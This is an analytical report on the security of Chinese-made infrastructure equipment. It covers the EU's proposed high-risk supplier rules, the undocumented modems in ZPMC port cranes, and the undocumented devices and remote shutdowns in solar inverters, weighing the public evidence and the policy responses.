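The Commission presented its revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act on January 20, 2026. It had considered issuing further voluntary toolboxes or making the existing one binding for telecom networks alone, but chose the broadest option, a framework that can cover any critical sector. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) names no country or company. According to Heise's *Digital Sovereignty*, the Commission now considers who built a router and which laws bind the maker at home, as well as whether the router has a backdoor.

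The procedure normally starts when national cybersecurity authorities jointly assess the risks in one supply chain. The Commission or any three member states can request this assessment. If the Commission believes there is a significant threat that requires action, it consults the governments and does the assessment itself.

Suppose the assessment, or even a public statement by one member state, suggests that a country poses a "serious and structural non-technical risk". The Commission then has to weigh several factors:

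- whether the country's laws, or its actual practices, make companies report software and hardware flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them
- whether it lacks independent courts and democratic controls that could correct the problem
- whether hackers controlled from the country have attacked others, and its government has been unable or unwilling to help stop them
- what EU risk assessments, member states and international organisations have reported about it

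The first factor matches China's 48-hour reporting rule so closely that the drafters surely had it in mind. It is also the best documented of the four, because the Chinese regulation is public. None of the factors requires a finding about a supplier's equipment, so the Commission could designate a country without alleging that any company there had planted anything in its equipment or helped its government. To designate a country, the Commission must adopt an implementing act, a decision that a committee of national representatives can block by a qualified majority.

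Once a country is on the list, every company established there becomes a high-risk supplier, as does any company elsewhere that is controlled by the state, by a company based there or by one of the country's nationals. Control means decisive influence, direct or through intermediaries. Cullen International, a regulatory research firm, notes that having executive management in the country also counts. Read literally, the definition would cover a European manufacturer's subsidiary in China if that subsidiary supplied parts.

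To draw up the lists, the Commission maps the suppliers in a market and asks about their ownership. It may treat a company that does not answer as high-risk. A company can comment on the preliminary findings, but these deal only with where it is established and who controls it, so Huawei, for example, could not argue at this stage that its equipment is safe.

A high-risk supplier would have to request an exemption, pay a fee and wait up to nine months. It must offer "clear evidence" of measures that rule out any possible undue interference by its home state. British inspectors' experience with Huawei's code suggests that this would be hard. Because the Commission can attach audits and time limits to an exemption, a partial one for less sensitive products seems more plausible.

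Once a supplier is designated high-risk, it immediately loses access to European cybersecurity certificates and can no longer work on the related standards. It also loses EU funding and public contracts where its components would go into "key ICT assets", the parts of a system that the rules classify as sensitive. Banning private purchases takes more steps. Outside telecoms, the Commission must first identify a sector's key assets, then consider the economic damage and whether other suppliers exist. It can then forbid certain types of organisation to use the components, with a transition period.

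It can also choose milder measures, such as requiring operators to split their networks into segments, have hardware and software tested, use vetted staff, or disable remote access to key assets. Disabling remote access directly addresses remote sabotage and costs much less than replacing equipment, but it slows updates.

The draft also lets the Commission act against a single company rather than its country. In "exceptional circumstances", when the company's components pose a significant risk to at least three member states, the Commission can prohibit its products by name after hearing its case. In January, this appeared to be a power the Commission would hold in reserve.

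### Telecom deadlines and the other critical sectors

For telecom networks the proposal is stricter, because it specifies the key assets in an annex and requires operators to remove high-risk suppliers from them. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to do this after the Commission publishes the relevant list of suppliers. If Parliament and governments agreed on the law in 2027 and the list followed a year later, the deadline would fall in 2031, more than three years after Britain's. The Commission could also amend the annex as technology changes, and Cullen International expects that this might extend the restrictions to 6G.

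The same duty applies to fixed and satellite networks, but the Commission would set their timetable later. Reuters reported at the launch that fixed networks include fibre-optic and submarine cables. National authorities could fine an organisation up to 7% of its annual turnover for ignoring a ban, according to Cullen International.

Telecoms is one of 18 critical sectors in the proposal, according to the European Parliament's summary of the bill, *Cybersecurity Act 2*. The list comes from an existing cybersecurity directive and includes energy, transport, health, water, banking and digital infrastructure (including data centres and cloud services). Bertuzzi (2026), in *Telecom, priority sectors to face EU mandatory phaseout of risky IT equipment*, adds that the rules could later also affect medical devices and semiconductors.

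A data-centre operator would not have to remove any equipment as soon as the law took effect. The Commission would first need a risk assessment of the supply chain, then a decision on which assets are key, and then a ban or a milder measure. Because the powers concern information and communications technology, they would apply more easily to a networked controller in a building's power system than to a plain transformer.

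### What removal would cost

The European Commission estimates that phasing out high-risk equipment would cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year, but its documents differ on how long that would last. The *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives a transition of three years, which makes €10 billion to €13 billion in total. The memorandum attached to the proposal gives the same annual figures for five years, or €17 billion to €21.5 billion. The Commission probably meant three years, which matches the 36-month limit. Investment in trusted suppliers could add up to €2 billion a year.

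The Commission also expects the whole package to save businesses around €15 billion over five years. Those savings come from simpler compliance rules, so they would go largely to companies that have no Huawei equipment to replace.

Industry estimates are higher. In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimated that a ban on Chinese suppliers would add €55 billion to the cost of 5G in Europe and delay it by 18 months. It attributed about half of the increase to higher prices, because operators would have fewer suppliers. The GSMA was lobbying against a ban. Its figure doesn't contradict the Commission's, because it covers building networks as well as removing equipment. But the GSMA is right that having fewer suppliers would raise prices, which an estimate of replacement costs alone would miss. *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported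 that Deutsche Telekom called on the German government in November 2026 to resist the law.

### Beijing's objections and the retreat from naming countries

China objected within a day. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the plan lacked a factual basis and politicised cybersecurity, and warned of "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). The ministry also said Chinese companies had never endangered Europe's national security, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei*. Huawei argued that excluding suppliers by country of origin, without evidence or technical standards, would violate the EU's principles of fairness and proportionality as well as its trade commitments.

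At a World Trade Organization (WTO) meeting in Geneva in June, China asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions on countries of concern and high-risk suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reported that China's trade promotion council repeated the complaint in July and asked for rules based on performance. The trade argument has some merit, because although WTO rules have an exception for essential security interests, past panels have not given governments complete discretion to invoke it.

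European governments probably worried more about retaliation than about a lawsuit. Sweden excluded Huawei in October 2020. The following July, Ericsson won about 2% of a large Chinese 5G tender, down from about 11% the year before. German carmakers and machine builders have much more to lose in China than Ericsson had.

Some governments also disliked the transfer of power. The proposal says states may still take further national security measures, which protects governments that want to be stricter than Brussels but offers little to those that want to be more lenient. Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, El Español reported in October, and the country's governing Socialists opposed a plan for a Huawei ban that the European Parliament was due to present in September.

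In late November 2026 the governments dropped the most contested measure, the power to designate countries, for fear of Chinese retaliation, according to a Politico report that Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) and other outlets relayed. Kitson (2026) notes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* that regulators could still ban individual companies' equipment or order its removal. Assessments of each sector would include risks from countries outside the EU without singling out any country. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called it problematic and thought that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

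In early December the proposal was still not law. Parliament has an equal say with the governments and could try to restore the power to designate countries. Without that power, much of the January text needs rewriting, because the lists of high-risk suppliers and the 36-month deadline tied to them depended mainly on designated countries. Huawei and ZTE would be fairly easy to list by name, since the Commission has publicly judged both. Less familiar Chinese suppliers in energy or data centres would each need a separate case, which takes longer and gives each company more to contest. The Commission would also have to state its objections to each supplier, which designating countries would largely have avoided.

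## Cellular modems in Chinese-made port cranes

Inspectors at American ports found undocumented cellular modems on cranes built by ZPMC (Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries), a Chinese state-owned company. By contrast, the governments that restricted Huawei never published evidence of hidden hardware in its equipment. In September 2024, two committees of the US House of Representatives called the modems a backdoor, while port staff thought they collected maintenance data. The public evidence does not establish who ordered the modems or why, but it shows fairly clearly what someone could have done with one.

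### How a ship-to-shore crane works

A ship-to-shore crane moves containers between a ship and the quay. It runs along the waterside, and its long arm, called a boom, reaches over the ship. The operator looks straight down at the spreader from a cabin that travels along the boom. The spreader is a steel frame that hangs from cables and locks on to the container. A modern crane weighs nearly 2,000 tons and can lift containers of up to 100 tons, according to U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *2025 CTIME Chinese Cranes Special Edition*.

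Computers control the electric motors that do a crane's lifting. The most important are programmable logic controllers, rugged industrial computers in a room at the top of the crane. Each runs a program written for that crane. Ordinary PCs in the cabin and the equipment room monitor thousands of devices, and technicians use them to load programs into the controllers. Someone who took over one of these PCs might be able to change how the crane moves. On newer cranes, software also moves the cabin to stop the container from swinging, which lets a novice operator work about as fast as a veteran.

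Some features depend on outside connections. Cameras on the crane photograph the numbers painted on containers, and ZPMC cranes send the images over the internet to ABB, a Swiss engineering company, whose computers send back the text. ABB also makes a wireless controller for these cranes that lets a technician on the ground override the operator in the cabin and control every function. The Coast Guard had not yet assessed the controller's overall security. Technicians often install their own remote-access software because the computers are as high up as the top of a 20-storey building and the elevator is slow.

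### How ZPMC came to dominate American ports

The Californian company Paceco built the first container crane in the late 1950s, but American production ended in the late 1980s. ZPMC, founded in 1992, won the market with low prices and an unusual delivery method. It shipped finished cranes upright on its own vessels, so ports did not have to give up quay space for months while a supplier assembled them. By February 2024, American ports had more than 200 Chinese-made cranes, nearly 80% of the total, as McLaughlin (2024) reported for NPR. ZPMC had made most of them.

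The House committees attributed ZPMC's low bids to subsidies, citing tens of millions of dollars of them in its 2022 accounts. ZPMC's revenue that year was more than $4 billion, so direct subsidies of that size would explain only a small part of the price gap. The Coast Guard also mentions cheap labour and subsidised steel, which are harder to measure and probably matter more.

ZPMC is state-owned, so whether Beijing could compel it to help is a simpler question than it was for Huawei.

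### What the House committees documented

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began writing to officials and suppliers about the cranes in 2023. Their Republican majorities wrote the 51-page final report, which has a classified annex. They had already published the main discovery in March 2024, in the Select Committee's *Letter to DHS on CCP-Backed Company Operating at U.S. Ports* (2024).

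According to that statement, investigators found modems on crane components at one seaport and another modem at a second port, in the server room that housed the cranes' firewall and networking equipment. The statement gives no total, but The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported more than a dozen modems at the first port. The number grew in later coverage, and The Maritime Executive's *Chinese-Built Port Cranes May Be Able to Call Home On Their Own* (2024) reports "dozens of cranes" with modems. In September the committees made the broader claim that ZPMC cranes typically arrive with modems installed (Angell, *Covert entry*, 2024), but they have not published a count to support "typically".

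The modems were connected to Linux computers on the cranes, and some had active connections to the cranes' operational components. No contract between ZPMC and the ports included them. According to Angell, even cranes whose buyers had declined remote monitoring had them. A congressional aide told CNN's Lyngaas that the modems were already in place when port staff travelled to China to inspect new cranes before delivery (*Congressional probe finds communications gear in Chinese cranes, raising spying concerns*). This is good evidence that the cranes had undocumented capabilities.

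The evidence about why the modems were installed is much weaker. Staff at some ports told the committees they believed the modems might be for maintenance, monitoring or collecting usage data. The committees largely accepted this. Matishak's *Chinese-made port cranes in US included 'backdoor' modems, House report says* quotes them as writing that the modems "were intended for the collection of usage data on certain equipment". The committees called the modems a backdoor because the devices bypassed the ports' firewalls and someone might use them to disrupt operations. They had not found proof of a plan for sabotage, though the word "backdoor" could easily suggest that they had.

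They also wrote that the identity of the modems' installers "remains unclear", though they thought it was probably ZPMC. They might have explored more publicly the possibility that the parts' own makers installed them. Ports often choose spreaders from specialist firms such as Sweden's Bromma, and a spreader maker has its own reasons to want usage data. The Coast Guard has not said who made the spreader on which it found an undocumented modem. Naming the maker would help to settle the question and would reveal little about the port.

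ZPMC had also repeatedly requested remote access, especially at West Coast ports. The committees considered this militarily significant because those ports would help supply Taiwan in a war. But the two busiest American container ports, Los Angeles and Long Beach, are also on the West Coast, so a company interested only in servicing its cranes would ask there too. According to the report, the pressure on ports is largely commercial, since a customer who refuses access may struggle to get the lowest price or a good warranty. The Watch (2024), a US military magazine, quotes the committees' statement that "many cave to the pressure".

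### ABB's parts and the Baltimore ship

ABB makes control systems and motor drives for many ZPMC cranes. Under many of the contracts the committees reviewed, outside suppliers sent critical internal parts to ZPMC in China for installation, so ZPMC's workers could access the parts before any American customer did. The committees added that the contracts did not forbid unauthorised changes to the equipment. They were also concerned that ZPMC's factory is close to a shipyard that builds the Chinese navy's most advanced warships.

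These facts show that someone could have tampered with the parts, but the committees did not publish an example of an altered ABB part. A buyer could remove much of the risk by having ABB's engineers install the parts and check them again on arrival. An American port may still assume that a crane's electronics are safe because their supplier is Swiss, and the committees were right to question that assumption.

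US lawmakers' dispute with ABB was also about the company's conduct. In July 2023 they asked whether its business with Chinese state companies conflicted with its work for American government agencies. In January 2024 they asked the head of its American business to testify in public, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Swiss Company with Concerning Ties to Chinese State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). By March they were accusing ABB of failing to cooperate in good faith.

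The committees' letter to ZPMC contains one allegation of actual espionage equipment. It says that in 2021 the FBI found intelligence-gathering equipment on a ship that was delivering ZPMC cranes to Baltimore. The public letter does not describe the equipment or say who owned it. Even if the account is right, equipment found on the ship is weak evidence about the cranes it was carrying.

### How ZPMC, ABB and the ports replied

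ZPMC said in March 2024 that its cranes "do not pose a cybersecurity risk to any ports", according to Fox Business' *Chinese crane firm denies posing security risk at US ports amid investigation*. That claim is too strong for any crane with networked controls. The company also told the committees that it does not install the modems. If so, another firm installed them during manufacture, and ZPMC could help its case by naming that firm. A Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington called the concerns "entirely paranoia".

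ABB replied that it sells control and electrical equipment to many crane manufacturers, including Chinese ones that sell their cranes directly to American ports. This is accurate, but ABB did not say who checks its parts after ZPMC installs them.

The American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach caused by the cranes. Its chief executive, Cary Davis, told CNN that ports already worked with the Coast Guard and private specialists on inspections. The association's members have an interest in playing down the danger because they would have to pay for new cranes. But the Coast Guard's public findings are consistent with the association's statement about breaches.

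Marco Ayala, an industrial security specialist with long experience in the maritime sector, told Lyngaas that much maritime and oil machinery contains modems for remote maintenance. He said operators do not always document these modems well, which creates security risks.

### What Coast Guard inspectors found

The Coast Guard has looked at the cranes more closely than any other American agency. Its cyber teams carried out 11 missions at seven commercial ports that the military relies on for deployments and spent hundreds of days monitoring crane networks, according to *CTIME 2024*, the Coast Guard's annual report on maritime cyber security. On some missions they put sensors inside the cranes, next to the controllers, while on others they monitored only the gateway between the port's network and a group of cranes, where a sensor would miss a crane modem's radio traffic.

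The Coast Guard's account of one modem is the best technical evidence. The modem was on a spreader but missing from the electrical schematics. It was connected to a Linux device that had full control of the spreader, so someone who got in through the modem could have disrupted or disabled it, probably overriding the operator. The modems had no role in the cranes' normal operation, and the ports have since removed them.

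The Coast Guard describes the modem as able to reach the spreader, but does not say it could reach the hoist or the motors that move the whole crane. Losing the spreader still puts a crane out of action, but terminals usually keep spares because spreaders are often hit, and fitting one is a much smaller job than repairing a damaged crane.

The inspectors also found modems that crane elevators use to call the emergency services if someone gets stuck. These modems did not appear to have any digital connection to the crane's controls, so the number of modems alone is a poor measure of danger.

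Most of the teams' findings were more ordinary security problems. Some cranes' computers ran Windows XP or other systems that Microsoft had stopped supporting years earlier. Staff shared administrator passwords, and some remote-login services were open to the internet. A hacker might be able to use these weaknesses to break in without the modem. The Coast Guard noted that it finds similar problems in other industrial systems, so they have little to do with where the crane was built.

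Rear Admiral John Vann, then head of Coast Guard Cyber Command, told a House hearing in February 2024 that inspectors had found "vulnerabilities that are there by design". Defense Daily's *Coast Guard Sees Cyber Vulnerabilities In Chinese-Built Port Cranes* explains that he was referring to open connections for monitoring and maintenance, and that the inspections had found no evidence of tampering. Vann also said the teams had not found malware.

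In its later special edition, Coast Guard Cyber Command reported that it had still not seen any malicious activity on the cranes. It cautioned that most missions had looked for weaknesses rather than intruders. It also said a skilled intruder would probably use the crane's own features, which would look like normal work, especially where staff share accounts and nobody keeps central logs. The inspections are therefore decent evidence against crude malware but can't rule out a careful intruder. None of their public findings show malicious design.

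### Orders to the ports

President Biden signed an executive order on port security on February 21, 2024, a week before Vann's testimony. It let the Coast Guard require ports and ships to fix cyber weaknesses, and it required them to report cyber incidents. The White House also announced more than $20 billion for ports over five years, according to Holland & Knight's *White House, U.S. Coast Guard Seek to Address Maritime Cyber Espionage* (2024). The money was for port infrastructure in general, including cranes, though some news reports described it all as funding for an American crane industry.

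The Coast Guard issued a directive to owners and operators of Chinese-made cranes the same week and added requirements that November in *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-5* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2024). It cited the number of Chinese cranes in the country, their built-in remote access, and intelligence about China's interest in disrupting American infrastructure. The detailed requirements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are or how many ports comply.

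The Coast Guard's public advice is probably a fair guide. It tells operators to remove every modem the crane does not need, block all network traffic except what they allow, and disconnect the crane's systems from the internet if they can. If a vendor needs access for maintenance, the port should plug in one designated cable and unplug it afterwards. The Coast Guard found that the ports with the best security had argued with vendors over remote access before signing the contract.

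These measures cost far less than new cranes. Egon Rinderer, an executive at the security company Shift5, argued in Axios' *Why China hawks care so much about cranes* (2024) that ports need not remove every crane, because cranes are technically simple and the government might develop a patch. A patch may be harder to develop than he suggests, since engineers would have to adapt it to controllers whose programs differ from crane to crane. But he seems right that ports need not remove them all. Disconnection is more realistic for cranes than it was for Huawei's base stations, because a crane can keep lifting containers without a connection to its maker, whereas a mobile network would soon become insecure without its supplier's updates.

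The weakness of disconnecting modems is that ports have to keep doing it, because technicians can reconnect a crane for convenience and a new spreader can arrive with a new modem. A broader Coast Guard rule, which took effect in July 2025, gives ports until July 2027 to submit cybersecurity plans. A 2025 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Coast Guard had not fully worked out what skills its cyber staff needed.

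Ordinary criminals, meanwhile, are doing documented damage. According to *CTIME 2024*, the Akira ransomware group compromised user accounts at an American port in 2024. Murray (2026) wrote in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats*, the Coast Guard's summary of the next edition, published in June 2026, that the biggest threats to American ports were often as basic as a phishing email.

### Tariffs and the search for other suppliers

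The Biden administration put a 25% tariff on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes in September 2024. It exempted cranes that ports had ordered before May 14 of that year, provided they arrived within two years. The port authorities' association had told the government that seven ports were waiting for 35 Chinese cranes, and that the tariff would cost them at least $131 million. Those figures imply a price of about $15 million per crane.

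The Trump administration went much further in October 2025, when USTR (2025), the president's trade office, announced an additional 100% duty starting on November 9. It applied to cranes made in China and to cranes made elsewhere by Chinese-controlled companies. It also covered cranes with Chinese components, according to Supply Chain Dive. That could affect the European and Asian manufacturers Washington wanted ports to use, since they also buy parts or steelwork in China.

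The duty was in effect for one day before USTR suspended it for a year from November 10, along with fees on Chinese ships (USTR, 2025). President Trump and President Xi had agreed on a trade truce at the end of October. Most of the roughly 70 comments USTR received supported the suspension. The port authorities' association also welcomed it, according to Maritime Professional's *AAPA Proposes Alternative Policies to USTR*. The suspension did not cover the 25% tariff, which came from an earlier investigation into Chinese technology practices.

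In October 2026 the trade office proposed extending the suspension of both the fees and the associated duties by two months, to January 9, 2027, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Proposes Extending Suspension of Port Fees on Chinese-Linked Vessels* (2026). It formally extended the suspension on November 10, according to Schuler's *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension* (2026), to allow more time for talks with China about its shipping and shipbuilding industries. A port choosing a supplier in December 2026 therefore could not know whether a Chinese crane would cost twice as much by the time it arrived. That uncertainty may discourage Chinese orders, but it is a weak basis for building a crane factory in the United States.

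Konecranes of Finland, Mitsui of Japan and Liebherr, which has a crane factory in Ireland, all make ship-to-shore cranes. Axios reported that European competitors charge much more than ZPMC, but like-for-like prices are rarely public. Even with ZPMC, a port can expect to wait roughly two years after signing a contract, judging by the time allowed under the 2024 exemption. A smaller manufacturer with a sudden rush of American orders would probably take longer. Cranes also last for decades, so ZPMC's share of the cranes in use would fall slowly even if it never sold another one in the United States.

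The plan for American production relies on Paceco, an old crane brand now owned by Mitsui. In February 2024 the White House said that Paceco intended to make cranes in the United States again, once it had chosen a site and partners. Rob Silvers, then a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, promoted the project that September as a long-term source of supply. Ports would get cranes from a trusted company, but the cranes would still need remote maintenance and have many of the ordinary software weaknesses the Coast Guard found.

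### What disabling the cranes at one port would do

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2006 that an unexpected one-week closure of the container ports at Los Angeles and Long Beach would cost the American economy $65 million to $150 million a day. Prices have risen by more than half since then. The estimate is far below the $1 billion a day often quoted for the 2002 labour dispute, which shut 29 West Coast ports for ten days. Part of the difference comes from what is counted as a loss. Counting the full value of stranded cargo overstates the loss, because goods that arrive late are usually still worth something.

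In a more recent example, a container ship brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024 and blocked the channel to most of the port, which did not fully reopen until June. The port's cranes were undamaged but nearly idle. Shipping companies sent containers to New York, Norfolk and other ports, which handled most of them, and the worst losses fell on dockworkers, truck drivers and local businesses. An attacker who disabled the cranes at a single port would probably cause a similar, mostly regional loss. The disruption might end sooner, because technicians can replace a spreader or reload a controller's program faster than salvage crews can clear a bridge.

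Physical damage would take longer to repair. Coast Guard Cyber Command describes a possible attack in which someone with detailed knowledge of a crane reprograms its controllers, perhaps using configuration files stolen from the poorly protected PCs. A less skilled attacker could encrypt the PCs and demand a ransom. In July 2023, criminals stopped container handling at the Japanese port of Nagoya for more than two days by encrypting the system that tracks containers, without attacking the cranes.

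Military planners worry that cranes at many ports could fail at once during a crisis over Taiwan, when diverting ships to other ports would no longer work. This is more plausible because ZPMC made many of the cranes and they have similar equipment. An attacker would still need a way into each port's cranes. Undocumented modems could provide one, but the public evidence of them comes from only a few ports. Crane failures would also affect military supplies more than vehicles. Ammunition, spare parts and food often travel in containers, which need cranes, while tanks and trucks mostly drive onto ships over ramps.

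## What was found inside Chinese-made solar inverters

Eight months after the House committees published their report on crane modems, Reuters made a similar claim about solar inverters, with much less public evidence. An inverter sets how much power a solar panel or battery delivers to the grid, and most new ones connect to the internet. The world has almost 3,000 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels, all of which need inverters, and China has about 80% of inverter manufacturing capacity, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). For comparison, a large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW.

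### The Reuters report

On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to look for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. The story, which TechCentral republished, relied on two people who declined to be named because they lacked permission to speak to the press. One of them said that over the previous nine months experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

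The two people would not name the makers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had opened, so readers could not tell how common the devices were. The story also left out the technical details that mattered most in the crane case, such as whether the devices were connected to the control electronics and whether anyone had switched them on. A cellular radio needs an account with a phone company, normally an American one in the United States. Investigators could have asked that company whether a radio had ever connected and where it had sent data, but the story mentions no such records.

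The sources' interpretation went well beyond these facts. They said the devices could let someone bypass firewalls, and one called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid". Even if that were right, it would describe only a capability. Mike Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency, told Reuters that China sees value in putting American infrastructure at risk. His comment was about Chinese strategy and added no information about the devices. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements".

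In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. Schneier is a well-known American security expert with no obvious stake in the inverter business. The solar trade press could not verify the story, according to pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025). The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese companies, called the report "very concerning".

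The US Energy Department did not confirm the discoveries. A spokesman told Reuters that there were significant challenges with manufacturers disclosing and documenting what their products can do. He added that "this functionality may not have malicious intent", but that buyers needed to know about it. The department probably would not have answered this way if it had found nothing.

### The Energy Department's inspections

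The department's own analysis, dated January 20, 2026, went to companies in the energy industry but not to the public. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices*, the department's national laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found two that communicated in ways the official documentation did not describe. They judged both differences "non-malicious" and "non-intentional".

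The department's explanation was that the documents supplied with an inverter often list only the communication features that someone has activated. This is plausible where several models share a circuit board, but if the unused part is a working radio, a later firmware update might still switch it on. The department advised owners to check for themselves which communication protocols their inverters use and to disable any they do not need. It also noted that makers may keep access for warranty or safety purposes, and that contracts often allow this "as required", so the owner has little idea when the maker will connect.

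In February, Groom reported the analysis's main conclusion for Reuters: the department had found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined". This covers only wireless functions, so it does not rule out a shutdown command hidden in firmware that arrives over an ordinary cable. The department also recommended detailed firmware analysis and the use of American companies for operation and maintenance, so it evidently did not consider physical inspection sufficient.

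The two discrepancies may be the devices that Reuters' sources described. If so, the devices existed, but the sources' conclusions about them were wrong or at least premature. The sources may also have meant other inverters. Outsiders can't tell which, because the department has not published the models it inspected or how it chose them. The public evidence supports the conclusion that a small number of inverters had undocumented capabilities, for which the agency that examined them gave an ordinary explanation.

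### What a sample of 30 can rule out

Suppose the laboratories had picked their 30 inverters at random from all the Chinese-made inverters in the United States, and would have recognised any malicious device. If a share *p* of all these inverters contained one, the chance that none of the 30 did would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the true share. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* when a sample of *n* items contains no cases, which gives 10% here.

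The inspections are therefore good evidence that Chinese makers don't routinely put malicious radios in their inverters, but poor evidence that they never do. To bring the upper bound on the share of affected inverters down to 1%, the laboratories would have needed about 300 inspections, and for 0.1% about 3,000. One-tenth of a 100 GW fleet would be 10 GW, which is far more than most grids can lose at once without trouble.

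Two of the 30 inverters, or about 7%, had incomplete documentation, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Undocumented features may therefore be fairly common, which fits the department's view that they come from careless paperwork.

The sample was probably not random. The result is more reassuring than the arithmetic suggests if the laboratories chose the models that worried them most, and less reassuring if makers or utilities volunteered the equipment. A radio that is part of a model's standard design should be visible in any unit of that model, but 30 inspections can cover at most 30 models. The upper bound also assumes that inspectors would recognise any malicious device. If they would have noticed only half of such devices, the bound rises to about 19%.

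This kind of sampling would almost always miss targeted implants. An intelligence service that wanted to cut power to a naval base might alter 50 inverters in a batch of 100,000, rather than one in ten, and make sure they went to solar farms near the base. Thirty random inspections would then have about a 1.5% chance of including one of them. Inspectors would have a better chance if they started with the inverters near the base.

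However many inverters the laboratories open, they also cannot rule out a harmful update that the maker sends later.

Reuters' most specific claim concerned cellular radios in batteries, but neither pv magazine nor Groom reports that the department inspected any batteries for its analysis. The bound for inverters can't be applied to batteries, which are a different product with different suppliers. The battery claim therefore still depends on one unnamed person, and the department has neither supported nor refuted it in public.

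### The Danish circuit boards

A week after the Reuters story, the trade association Green Power Denmark announced that a routine examination had turned up unexplained components on imported circuit boards intended for equipment in Denmark's energy supply. Jørgen Christensen, the association's technical director, would not say which country the boards came from, what the components could do or whether the equipment was for solar power, Jacobsen and McFarlane reported for Reuters. He said the supplier might have had no malicious intent, since makers sometimes design a board for several purposes, but that the components should not have been there. The association paused its work with the supplier and informed the authorities, DK Havenergi reported.

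In early June, Green Power Denmark said the components had nothing to do with solar inverters and that it saw no connection with the American reports, according to pv magazine. The timing had made the case look like European confirmation of the American discovery, and the European solar industry's trade body had cited it when calling for stricter rules. Green Power Denmark was still investigating and continued to withhold details.

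The Danish case is therefore not evidence about inverters, and since nobody named a country of origin, it is not evidence about China either. It does show the value of checking circuit boards before installation, because the Danes found the unexplained parts while they could still return the boards.

### The shutdown of Deye inverters

In November 2024, six months before the Reuters report, some American homeowners found that their inverters from the Chinese manufacturer Deye had stopped working. Deye also supplies hardware and software for inverters that the American company Sol-Ark sells under its own brand, but the affected units were Deye-branded and had reached the United States and Puerto Rico through unauthorised sellers. Messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements, according to EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor that responded to the shutdowns by promising its own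 customers better treatment.

Deye denied having controlled the inverters remotely. It told the German technology site heise online that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all of them in the United States. Deye said its contracts forbid distributors to sell models in the United States that lack American safety certification. It also said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised to operate, and that if the check fails, the message appears without anyone at Deye intervening. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the affected owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year.

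BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, however, interprets Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye had shut the inverters down over the internet and that only offline units would keep working. Reuters' sources said in May 2025 that inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been "disabled from China", in Utility Dive's words. No one has published a technical analysis or a reliable count of the affected inverters.

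The disagreement is about whether a person sent a command. On either account, Deye's software shut down working inverters in people's homes because of a dispute over where distributors could sell them. Deye had a reasonable argument about safety certification, but homeowners would hardly expect their inverters to stop for that reason. There is no sign that the Chinese government was involved or that anyone wanted to harm the grid.

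The Deye case is stronger evidence about sabotage than the hidden radios are, although it attracted less attention. To shut down the inverters, Deye needed only its own firmware and perhaps the normal internet connection, not an undocumented module. If Deye's description of an automatic check is accurate, a hostile version would be harder to stop than a remote command, because the shutdown instruction would already be inside the inverter and there might be no incoming message for a firewall to block.

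In Germany, an automatic firmware update left some of Deye's small inverters for balcony solar panels unable to feed in electricity, according to heise online's *Balcony power plants*. The problem seems to have mainly affected owners who had not fitted an external safety relay that Deye had supplied to make the inverters comply with a German standard. The update arrived even when owners' firewalls blocked a particular Deye address. Because a maker can use more than one server, an owner who wants to cut the connection has to block everything the inverter does not need.

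Outsiders may be able to use the same channel. In October 2026, *Sans mot de passe ni alerte* (Guyot, 2026) reported that a flaw in iSolarCloud, the online service of the Chinese maker Sungrow, had exposed 470,000 European solar installations to remote commands. Sungrow fixed it urgently. Grid operators in continental Europe have long planned for a sudden loss of 3 GW. An intruder who shut down all 470,000 installations would have caused a loss of that size if they were producing an average of about 6.4 kilowatts each.

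### How a mass shutdown would affect grid frequency

Electricity grids store very little energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. In Europe, the alternating current completes 50 back-and-forth cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz), and the large generators in conventional power stations spin in step with it. If many inverters stop at once, demand suddenly exceeds generation. The generators supply the difference from their own momentum, which slows them down and lowers the frequency.

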